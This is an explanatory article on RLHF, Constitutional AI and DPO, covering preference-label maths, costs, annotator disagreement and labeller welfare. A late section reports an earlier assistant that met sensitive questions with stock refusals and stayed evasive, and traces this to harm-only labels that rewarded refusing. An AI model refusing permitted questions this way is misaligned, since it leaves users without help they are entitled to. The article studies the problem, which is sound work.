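# RLHF, Constitutional AI and Direct Preference Optimization: What Each Costs in Human Labels and How Each Fails

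## How do the three methods turn judgements into training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Constitutional AI and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are methods of training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to answer questions well. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

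Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Someone has to write good examples, though, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer. All three methods build on such comparisons. Researchers began applying RLHF to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, and a group at Stanford published DPO in May 2023.

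### One prompt, two answers, one label

In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on various models, a user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's reply. A preference label records only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

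The label is the same whether the user wanted the correct name, liked the caution or favoured the longer reply. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, that Anthropic's annotators used for early Claude models, but says almost everyone reduces such ratings to "preferred" and "rejected" before training. Meta tried to keep the strength when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap between the two replies' scores where the preference was stronger. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk at larger scale.

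### From labels to a score

RLHF first uses the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually make it out of a language model, by swapping the layer that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs a score. Nobody supplies the correct scores. They have to come out of the comparisons, by way of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

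P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller would choose Ramaphosa about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

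Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity training reduces) is −log P(preferred beats rejected). At a predicted probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so the pairs that the model misorders change it most.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the label exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.5, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model that training could reach.

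A more serious limitation is that the formula depends on the assumption that each answer has a single level of quality, on which labellers agree apart from noise. If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Lambert lists circular preferences among the ways real judgements break the theory, along with preferences that drift over time or depend on how someone frames the question. DPO uses the same formula, so it has the same limitation.

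### What the reinforcement learning maximises

The reward model only scores answers. To change the answers themselves, RLHF treats the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt, and looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The average is over answers that the policy produces. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The developer sets β, which determines the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

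For a single answer the charge is β times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the policy's answers. Say the Ramaphosa answer had a probability of 10% at the start and training has raised it to 40%. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm about 1.39. With β at 0.1 the charge is 0.14, and the answer keeps 1.36 of its reward of 1.5. With β at 1 the charge is 1.39 and almost nothing is left. (A whole answer's real probability is far smaller than 10%, but only the ratio counts.)

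Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model learned from answers much like those of the SFT model, so its scores are accurate only for similar answers. Without the penalty, the policy could also collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

Ordinary gradient training cannot maximise the average reward directly, because the policy produces an answer by sampling discrete pieces of text, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning gets around this, classically with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the scores. PPO then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, while limiting how much one update can change the policy.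 The process repeats with the updated policy and a new batch.

The reward model can therefore apply a limited set of human labels to many new answers. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the new answers and no person judged them, so the labellers never saw most of the text that their judgements were used to reward.

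### A different judge, or a different loss

Constitutional AI uses a language model instead of people to judge which answers are less harmful (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). First, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers under a short list of written principles, then learns from the rewrites. Next, a language model reads pairs of answers together with one of the principles and picks the better answer. These AI labels are combined with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, which is then used for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

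Under this scheme, a person would still label the answers about the South African president, since that question is one of helpfulness. If the user asks for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, and one answer names an app for the job while the other explains why the assistant declines, the AI chooses between them. Its label can also carry more information than a human's single choice. Bai and colleagues took the probability that the judging model gave to each option and, in the basic version of the method, trained the reward model towards that probability, so the label could reflect how close the choice was.

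DPO keeps the labels and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the objective above has an exact solution, from which one can express the reward of an answer through the policy's own probabilities. They put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the policy on the labelled pairs directly, much as one trains a classifier:

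loss = −log σ(β × log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here π is the probability under the policy and π_ref the probability under the reference model. Before training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the recorded preference a probability of 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer. The difference of the logarithms is then 1.39, multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives 0.14, and the predicted preference rises to 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio for the preferred answer must exceed the ratio for the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. That factor is equivalent to a rise of about 10% per token over an answer of a hundred tokens (the pieces of text in which the model writes).

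### Two choices that do not depend on each other

The three names look like rivals on one list, but they answer different questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes Constitutional AI as a change in where the labels come from, with the optimisation objective left alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DPO as a separate departure, away from explicit reward models. Put together, that gives a grid:

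| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Direct loss on labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **People supply the labels** | Classic RLHF, as in InstructGPT | DPO in its original form |
| **An AI supplies the labels** | Constitutional AI (for harm) and other reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | DPO on AI-labelled pairs |

DPO saves computation and engineering work, but by itself it saves no human labels. The procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe begins by sampling two answers to every prompt and collecting human preferences between them, and Lambert says such methods work on "literally the same data" as RLHF. A developer can avoid paying for labels by reusing a public set of comparisons, but the same set could also train a reward model for RLHF.

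Constitutional AI keeps the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues write that once the labels exist, the rest of the pipeline is exactly that of RLHF. Constitutional AI can therefore have the same faults that come from optimising against a learned score. Faults in an AI's labels can also reach a model that never went through reinforcement learning.

A developer can make both changes at once, as Zhang (2025) did in *Constitution or Collapse?*. The study followed Anthropic's recipe on a much smaller model, Llama 3-8B, with DPO in place of PPO. GPT-4o produced about 6,000 labels by choosing between pairs of answers under Anthropic's published principles. On a collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, while the average score on a general conversation test fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The baseline model had gone through neither the rewriting stage nor DPO, so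 the figures don't show how much DPO contributed or whether PPO would have done better. The combination has since become common. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain labels from a strong AI model, including UltraFeedback and the data behind Tülu 3, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3.

In practice, a developer can choose a different source of labels for each topic, so one model may fall in several rows of the grid. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in a single DPO stage on more than 100,000 pairs from mixed sources. An in-house reward model scored the answers for writing tasks, and people annotated the pairs for instruction following. For safety, the developers prompted the model itself to refuse and marked its refusal as preferred. They had also tried refusals written by people, but these were so unlike the model's own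 writing that training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Although the DPO loss doesn't use a reward model, a developer may still use one to score the data beforehand, as happened here with the writing tasks.

Some preference pairs are labelled without a person or AI comparing the two answers. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions that each describe a personality in about ten first-person statements. A teacher model with the constitution in its instructions wrote the preferred answers, and the smaller model being trained wrote the rejected ones without it, so the label depends on which model wrote the answer. Human judgement still shapes the data through the wording of the constitution and the choice of teacher, but people make those choices once for the whole dataset.

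### Fresh answers and stored ones

The methods also differ in which answers they learn from. PPO learns from on-policy data, which are answers the current policy has just generated, while DPO usually learns from offline data, a fixed set of answer pairs collected beforehand. As the policy changes during training, the stored answers become less like those it would now generate.

The methods overlap more than the columns of the grid suggest. RLHF's reward model also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, then scores answers that look less and less like the ones in that set. DPO can start close to on-policy, as when Zhang drew both answers in each pair from the model that DPO then trained. Online variants of DPO keep sampling new pairs during training.

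Those variants need a judge for every new batch. Human annotators can hardly keep pace with a training run, whereas an AI judge or a reward model can label each pair as it appears. In principle, a developer can choose the loss and the source of labels independently, but in practice, using a direct loss on fresh answers requires automatic labels.

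## What do human preference labels cost?

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Developers have described datasets ranging from about ten thousand labelled pairs to more than a million. They also have to keep buying labels, because labels on an old model's answers are less useful for training a new one.

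### The price of one comparison

Simpler labels are cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, people labelled single comments for about 8 cents each. A preference label usually takes more reading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Nvidia built with paid annotators. The average example has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words in all. The annotator grades the pair on a six-step scale, writes a sentence or two to justify the grade, and may search the web to check facts.

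Published prices for preference labels differ by a factor of ten or more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, estimates that labeling a pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. The team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, so an outside buyer might not get the same price.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of commissioning new human data at $1.30 per example. The figure comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which reports that Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers to collect about 39,000 conversations. That works out to about $1.54 per conversation, and using the somewhat larger public version of the dataset lowers it to about $1.30.

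However, a conversation could include several comparisons. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so at four comparisons per conversation, they earned roughly 40 to 50 cents per comparison. That pay also covered writing the prompts. The $60,000 covers only the workers' pay, and Ganguli and colleagues say that engineers' time and computing would raise the total at least tenfold.

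Labels that require expert knowledge cost more. Nvidia required its labellers to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the head of one AI company on the need to hire lawyers as labellers. Another company, which was building an AI trainer for dementia carers, said the cost of its labels had risen 40% in a year because it needed specialists.

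### Buying from a vendor

Many developers buy labels through companies that recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per label, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. The buyer can't expect to use all of them. The first weeks are spent settling the instructions and correcting misunderstandings, and Lambert expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. If a buyer discards a third of the labels, each remaining label effectively costs 50% more.

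The schedule also causes waste. Vendors book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a developer whose model isn't ready can't easily postpone. The developer needs working training and evaluation systems from the start, because the data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement by then and still have to keep collecting. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never went into a final model.

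### How many labels developers have used

The best-documented totals are several years old. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so a million of them contain less information than a million separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together. Labellers also wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used about 13,000 prompts.

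Anthropic collected single comparisons during conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons and that the reward model was still improving with more data. Meta stopped collecting written examples for SFT at 27,540, partly because the model's own answers were often as good as those people wrote, and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

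| Dataset | Human preference data | Labellers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for about 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harm comparisons | Crowdworkers, about 30 of them regulars |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators working in weekly batches |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, with 3 to 5 annotators each | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |

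The HelpSteer3 figure is much smaller than Llama 2's, but it counts pairs, and at least three annotators judged each pair, making more than 120,000 judgements in total. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many human labels went into their current models. Lambert says that as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and that companies regard such data as a competitive advantage.

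### Why developers have to buy again

Stored comparisons become less useful as the model changes. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly fall on answers from a new version, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before each round of training. Anthropic did much the same, updating its models about weekly for five weeks and collecting 22,000 of its helpfulness comparisons on their answers. Crowdworkers preferred the models trained with this newer data. An experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported the result, though Bai and colleagues caution that their workers probably also got better during the project.

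Old labels still have some use, but they can't replace comparisons of the current model's answers. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its reward models' training data because it saw no harm from them.

New comparisons also become harder to make as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that choosing between answers got more difficult as conversations grew more sophisticated, and that reward models were less accurate when both answers scored highly. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where the annotator had called one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% where the annotator had called the difference negligible or was unsure, which is barely better than guessing. If a better model produces more near-ties, each label costs the same but is less useful for training.

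A new objective also requires new labels. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, so those labels can't be used to train a model when to refuse. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harm, as did those trained mainly on harmlessness at judging helpfulness.

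Small differences in the instructions can also matter. Nvidia asked its annotators to consider comments and coding style when they compared programs. A reward model trained only on these code labels scored 54.8% on a set of coding problems where only correctness counted and guessing would have scored 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the mismatch in criteria caused the low score. Anthropic had a problem with its labeling procedure, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers, chose the worse of two each time, and continued the conversation from that answer. Bai and colleagues concluded that this had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue from the better answer.

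### How often labellers disagree

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and members of a second group, who had not taken the company's screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The studies used different prompts and answers, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had better labellers.

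Some disagreement between labelers comes from asking them to judge helpfulness and safety in a single question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

People also disagree about pairs that aren't near-ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. In about 39% of the pairs, annotators chose different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset.

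Nvidia's own agreement figure for HelpSteer3 is 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. They kept the three annotations that agreed most for each pair and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two steps. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a similar process that raised initially low agreement on helpfulness ratings to 0.706. Filtering may well produce better training data, but the developer also pays for the discarded annotations, and the remaining labels overstate how much people agree.

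A simple calculation shows how noise affects the number of labels needed. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

OpenAI's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.84, and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.75. Random mistakes shrink the average signal in the labels to 2p − 1 times its error-free size, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows as 1/(2p − 1)², which equals 1/(2A − 1). This is 2.2 for OpenAI and 3.8 for Anthropic, so on these assumptions Anthropic's dataset would need about 1.7 times as many labels to be equally informative.

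A developer could instead pay several people to label each pair. If each label has an 84% chance of being right, a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time. But by the same calculation, three labels on three different pairs carry nearly twice as much information as three labels on one pair. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that single labels can't show where people disagree.

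Developers can also choose the pairs more carefully. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared random pairing with methods that use earlier results to decide what to compare next. The best method was a Swiss tournament, as in chess, with a rule that favoured informative pairings. It clearly beat the others when labels were scarce.

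All this assumes that labellers' mistakes are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Buying more labels from the same people would not correct this kind of error. Where labellers disagree because they hold different values, there may be no single better answer to find, even with a larger sample.

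### What DPO saves

Standard DPO on human data needs the same preference pairs as RLHF, so all these costs apply to it too. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer3 dataset, and Banerjee and colleagues used the same dataset to train policies with DPO.

The second study gives some idea of how many human labels a small project needs. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs, and had an AI judge compare the models' answers with reference answers. At $1.30 per pair, $100 to $1,000 bought 76 to 769 human-labelled pairs, and models trained on that many pairs from HelpSteer3 performed about the same as before training. Human data became competitive with AI-generated data only at 10,000 pairs, or $13,000.

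Training on a small dataset could make a model's summaries worse. Before training, the judge preferred Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries to the reference 41% of the time. After training on 230 human-labelled pairs, this fell to 20%. It recovered to 42% with about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800, and reached 53% with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the small dataset disrupted the model's existing skill but had too few examples to improve it.

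DPO reduces the work and computing needed after labelling. InstructGPT needed a separate reward model, which had 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. It also needed a value function, a model that predicts the reward during PPO, and the policy had to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs none of these, and the developer doesn't have to tune PPO, although they still have to set β. InstructGPT's largest SFT run took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Its reinforcement-learning run took 60, including some extra training on ordinary text that OpenAI mixed in.

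Standard DPO can learn only from prompts that have a labelled pair of responses, so a developer who uses it gives up the reward model's ability to generalize from the labels to new prompts.

### Do labels cost more than computing?

The value of DPO's savings depends partly on whether labels or computing take up more of the budget. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal cost of computing for leading models. They compared the total estimated revenues of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing costs of top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

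The two totals don't cover the same activity. A labelling company's revenue comes from all its customers and all kinds of work, including written answers and problems with checkable solutions as well as comparisons. The computing total counts only the final training runs of a few models, and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building the infrastructure. Both choices raise the ratio. But vendor revenue also leaves out what developers pay people they hire directly, which lowers the ratio.

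Scale AI reportedly took in about $870 million in 2024. At $1 to $10 each, that would pay for between 87 million and 870 million preference labels, or roughly 60 to 600 datasets the size of Llama 2's. It seems unlikely that developers bought so many comparisons from one company in a year, so much of the revenue probably came from other work.

Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor and don't expect it to continue at that rate. The ratio of data cost to computing cost is even higher in two case studies, at 28 and 167, but both figures assume about $100 for each expert-made example. The second case study covers 600 examples for teaching a model to write database queries, rather than choices between two answers.

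The 3.1 figure is some evidence that human data of all kinds had become a major expense by 2024, but it doesn't measure the cost of preference labels. The InstructGPT paper offers a closer, though older, comparison. It reports that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

### Reading harmful text

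Labellers also bear a burden that the price doesn't reflect. Goldman recounts that after ChatGPT's release, critics attacked OpenAI for outsourcing labelling work to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour. That work helped make the chatbot less toxic. Toxicity labelling means judging whether and how a single passage is harmful, rather than comparing answers, so the Kenyan wage is no guide to the price of a preference label. Most of the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

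Preference labellers may have to read disturbing material, particularly when they compare replies for harm. Ganguli and colleagues describe a project in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to make a model say harmful things. After each message, they read two replies and chose the more harmful one. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the conversations, and so did most of the reading. Most workers were paid by the task, at rates Anthropic set to reach at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour. Paying by the task encouraged shortcuts, and some workers reused one template to request insults about different groups.

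Anthropic warned workers about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. A separate group, paid at least $20 an hour, reviewed finished conversations. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. In an optional survey, their average rating for "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and some wrote that they enjoyed the work. But the survey had only 49 responses from 15 people, whom Anthropic had drawn from a group it already knew well. It covered tasks they had just finished, so it can't measure the effects of months of such work.

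Little other evidence is available. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that red-teamers have to act out harmful behaviour as well as read it, and that psychological research on the effects remains limited. Nvidia filtered unsafe prompts and answers out of HelpSteer3, so its annotators had less unsafe material to read, but a developer who wants human judgements about harmful requests still needs people to make them.

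## How much human labelling does Constitutional AI remove?

Constitutional AI removes the human labels about harm and keeps the ones about helpfulness. In Anthropic's original experiment, an AI made 182,831 of the 318,127 comparisons used to train the reward model, or about 57%. The method probably removed a smaller share of the human labels Anthropic would otherwise have bought, perhaps a quarter. The shares differ because AI labels are so cheap that the researchers made about four times as many harm labels as Anthropic had earlier collected from people.

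### Rewriting the model's own answers

Constitutional AI starts with a model that Bai and colleagues trained by ordinary RLHF, using human labels only for helpfulness. The model therefore tends to do whatever a user asks. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it agreed and recommended an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented name).

The researchers then added an instruction to the conversation to identify ways in which the model's last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers next instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In its new answer, the model advised strongly against hacking the wifi and warned of legal trouble.

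Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each revision. They put every prompt through four rounds, each starting from the previous revision. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers also gave it several worked examples.

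Most of the improvement came from the first revision. For a prompt about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision condemned theft and suggested food banks, and the next three mostly changed the wording. The critiques were often wrong. In the fourth round, for example, the model wrote that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, although the conversation had nothing to do with children. Large models did about as well when asked for a revision without a critique, while small models did worse. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

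In the last step of this stage, SFT, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, about 730,000 in total. The training examples for the wifi question paired it with a revised answer and left out the critique and the original VeryEasyHack answer. To keep the new model useful, the researchers mixed in about 270,000 answers that the helpful model had given to ordinary requests. The only example answers people had to write by hand were those in the worked examples.

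### Letting an AI choose between two answers

The fine-tuned model then generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn at random from another set of 16. One of these principles is an instruction to pick the less harmful answer, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The label is the pair of probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two answers, such as 90% and 10%.

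In the basic version, the feedback model was a pretrained language model that had not been trained on preference labels, and its prompt included some worked examples. In another version, the helpful RLHF model reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles produced a more robust reward model than using the same principle for every label.

Once the reward model has learned from these labels and the human ones, reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model. The policy trained on about 1.28 million prompts. People wrote 14% of them, and a language model generated the rest.

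Constitutional AI depends on whether a language model can tell which answer is better. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of answers they had ranked themselves. They wrote about half of the pairs for the test because models already scored well over 90% on the older ones. Reasoning step by step helped the larger models considerably. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that bigger models would match them.

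### What the 57% leaves out

At illustrative 2026 prices of $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, having people make all 318,127 comparisons would cost $318,127. Having an AI make the harm comparisons would reduce the total to $137,124, including $1,828 for the AI labels. That saves about $181,000, or 57%.

But a developer paying a dollar per label would be unlikely to buy 182,831 harm labels. Anthropic's earlier helpful and harmless dataset had about 44,000 harm labels. If the alternative was to use those alongside the 135,296 helpfulness labels, Constitutional AI removed about 25% of the human labels and saved about $42,000. Anthropic may have collected more harm labels by the time of the experiment, which would raise both figures.

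People also contributed in ways that a count of training labels misses.

| Human input that remained | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | Training the reward model (helpfulness labels also trained the starting model) |
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 | Provoking harmful answers, and serving as examples for a model that wrote 140,335 more |
| Principles | 16 for each stage | Guiding the revisions and the AI's choices |
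| Worked examples | A small set for each task | Showing the model the format of a critique, a revision or a choice |
| Evaluation comparisons | 18,409 | Measuring the finished models |

The red-team prompts came mostly from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming project. Bai and colleagues reused the crowdworkers' attacks but did not train the constitutional models on the crowdworkers' judgements. So people had already read a good deal of disturbing text before the AI produced its first label. A developer without such a collection would need people or another model to write some attacks.

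Evaluation was the larger continuing expense. The researchers collected 10,274 human comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to evaluate 24 versions of their models. At $1 each, these would cost ten times as much as all the AI-generated training labels. A developer who changes the principles can relabel the training data for less than $2,000, but may spend far more to find out whether people like the result.

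The principles took little time to write, but a careless one would affect about one in 16 of the AI's labels, or more than 11,000 of them. That matters far more than one careless label among 100,000. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group should redo them for real use. On the other hand, anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, which isn't possible with 100,000 comparisons.

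### Less harm at the same level of helpfulness

To compare the finished models, crowdworkers talked with two at a time and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The models trained with AI labels were significantly more harmless than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and only slightly less helpful. They were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, the final model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Over-trained models gave harsh responses or used stock phrases.

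The rewriting stage alone didn't achieve this. A model trained only on the revisions was less helpful than both kinds of RLHF model, and more harmful than the RLHF model trained on harm labels. It became less harmful than that model only after reinforcement learning using the AI's comparisons.

Bai and colleagues also tried to measure harm on an absolute scale. They trained a model to predict crowdworkers' ratings from 0 to 4, then used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training. The model trained with human harm labels became less harmful, as did both constitutional models. The researchers warn that individual workers may have used the scale differently, so the trends are more informative than the scores.

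### Why human labels had produced an evasive model

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, had a milder form of this problem. It often answered sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

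Bai and colleagues trace the model's tendency to refuse to the labels. Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers only which reply was more harmless or, in some of the work, more harmful. A flat refusal can't do any damage, so a worker who followed the instructions would often prefer it to a thoughtful reply that carried some risk. The reward model therefore learned to score refusals highly, which trained the policy to refuse.

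The constitutional models were almost never evasive. The revisions they were first trained on usually discussed the sensitive topic and explained the objection, as in the wifi example. When the researchers noticed the model overreacting, they rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would require writing new instructions and buying new labels.

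Still, the comparison favours the constitutional models, because Anthropic told the crowdworkers doing the evaluation to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The RLHF model had learned from labels collected under the old instructions, so the evaluation penalised it for evasiveness that its labellers had rewarded. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it kept getting more evasive. The new instructions probably also raised the score of the model trained only for helpfulness, which would explain why the two RLHF models scored closer together than in Anthropic's earlier work.

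Another difference was that the evaluators came from Surge AI, while most of the earlier labels had come from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Also, only the constitutional models had gone through the rewriting stage. The experiment is good evidence that the whole method produced the behaviour Anthropic now wanted, but it didn't test whether labels from people following the new instructions would have worked just as well.

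### The same answers, labelled by people and by an AI

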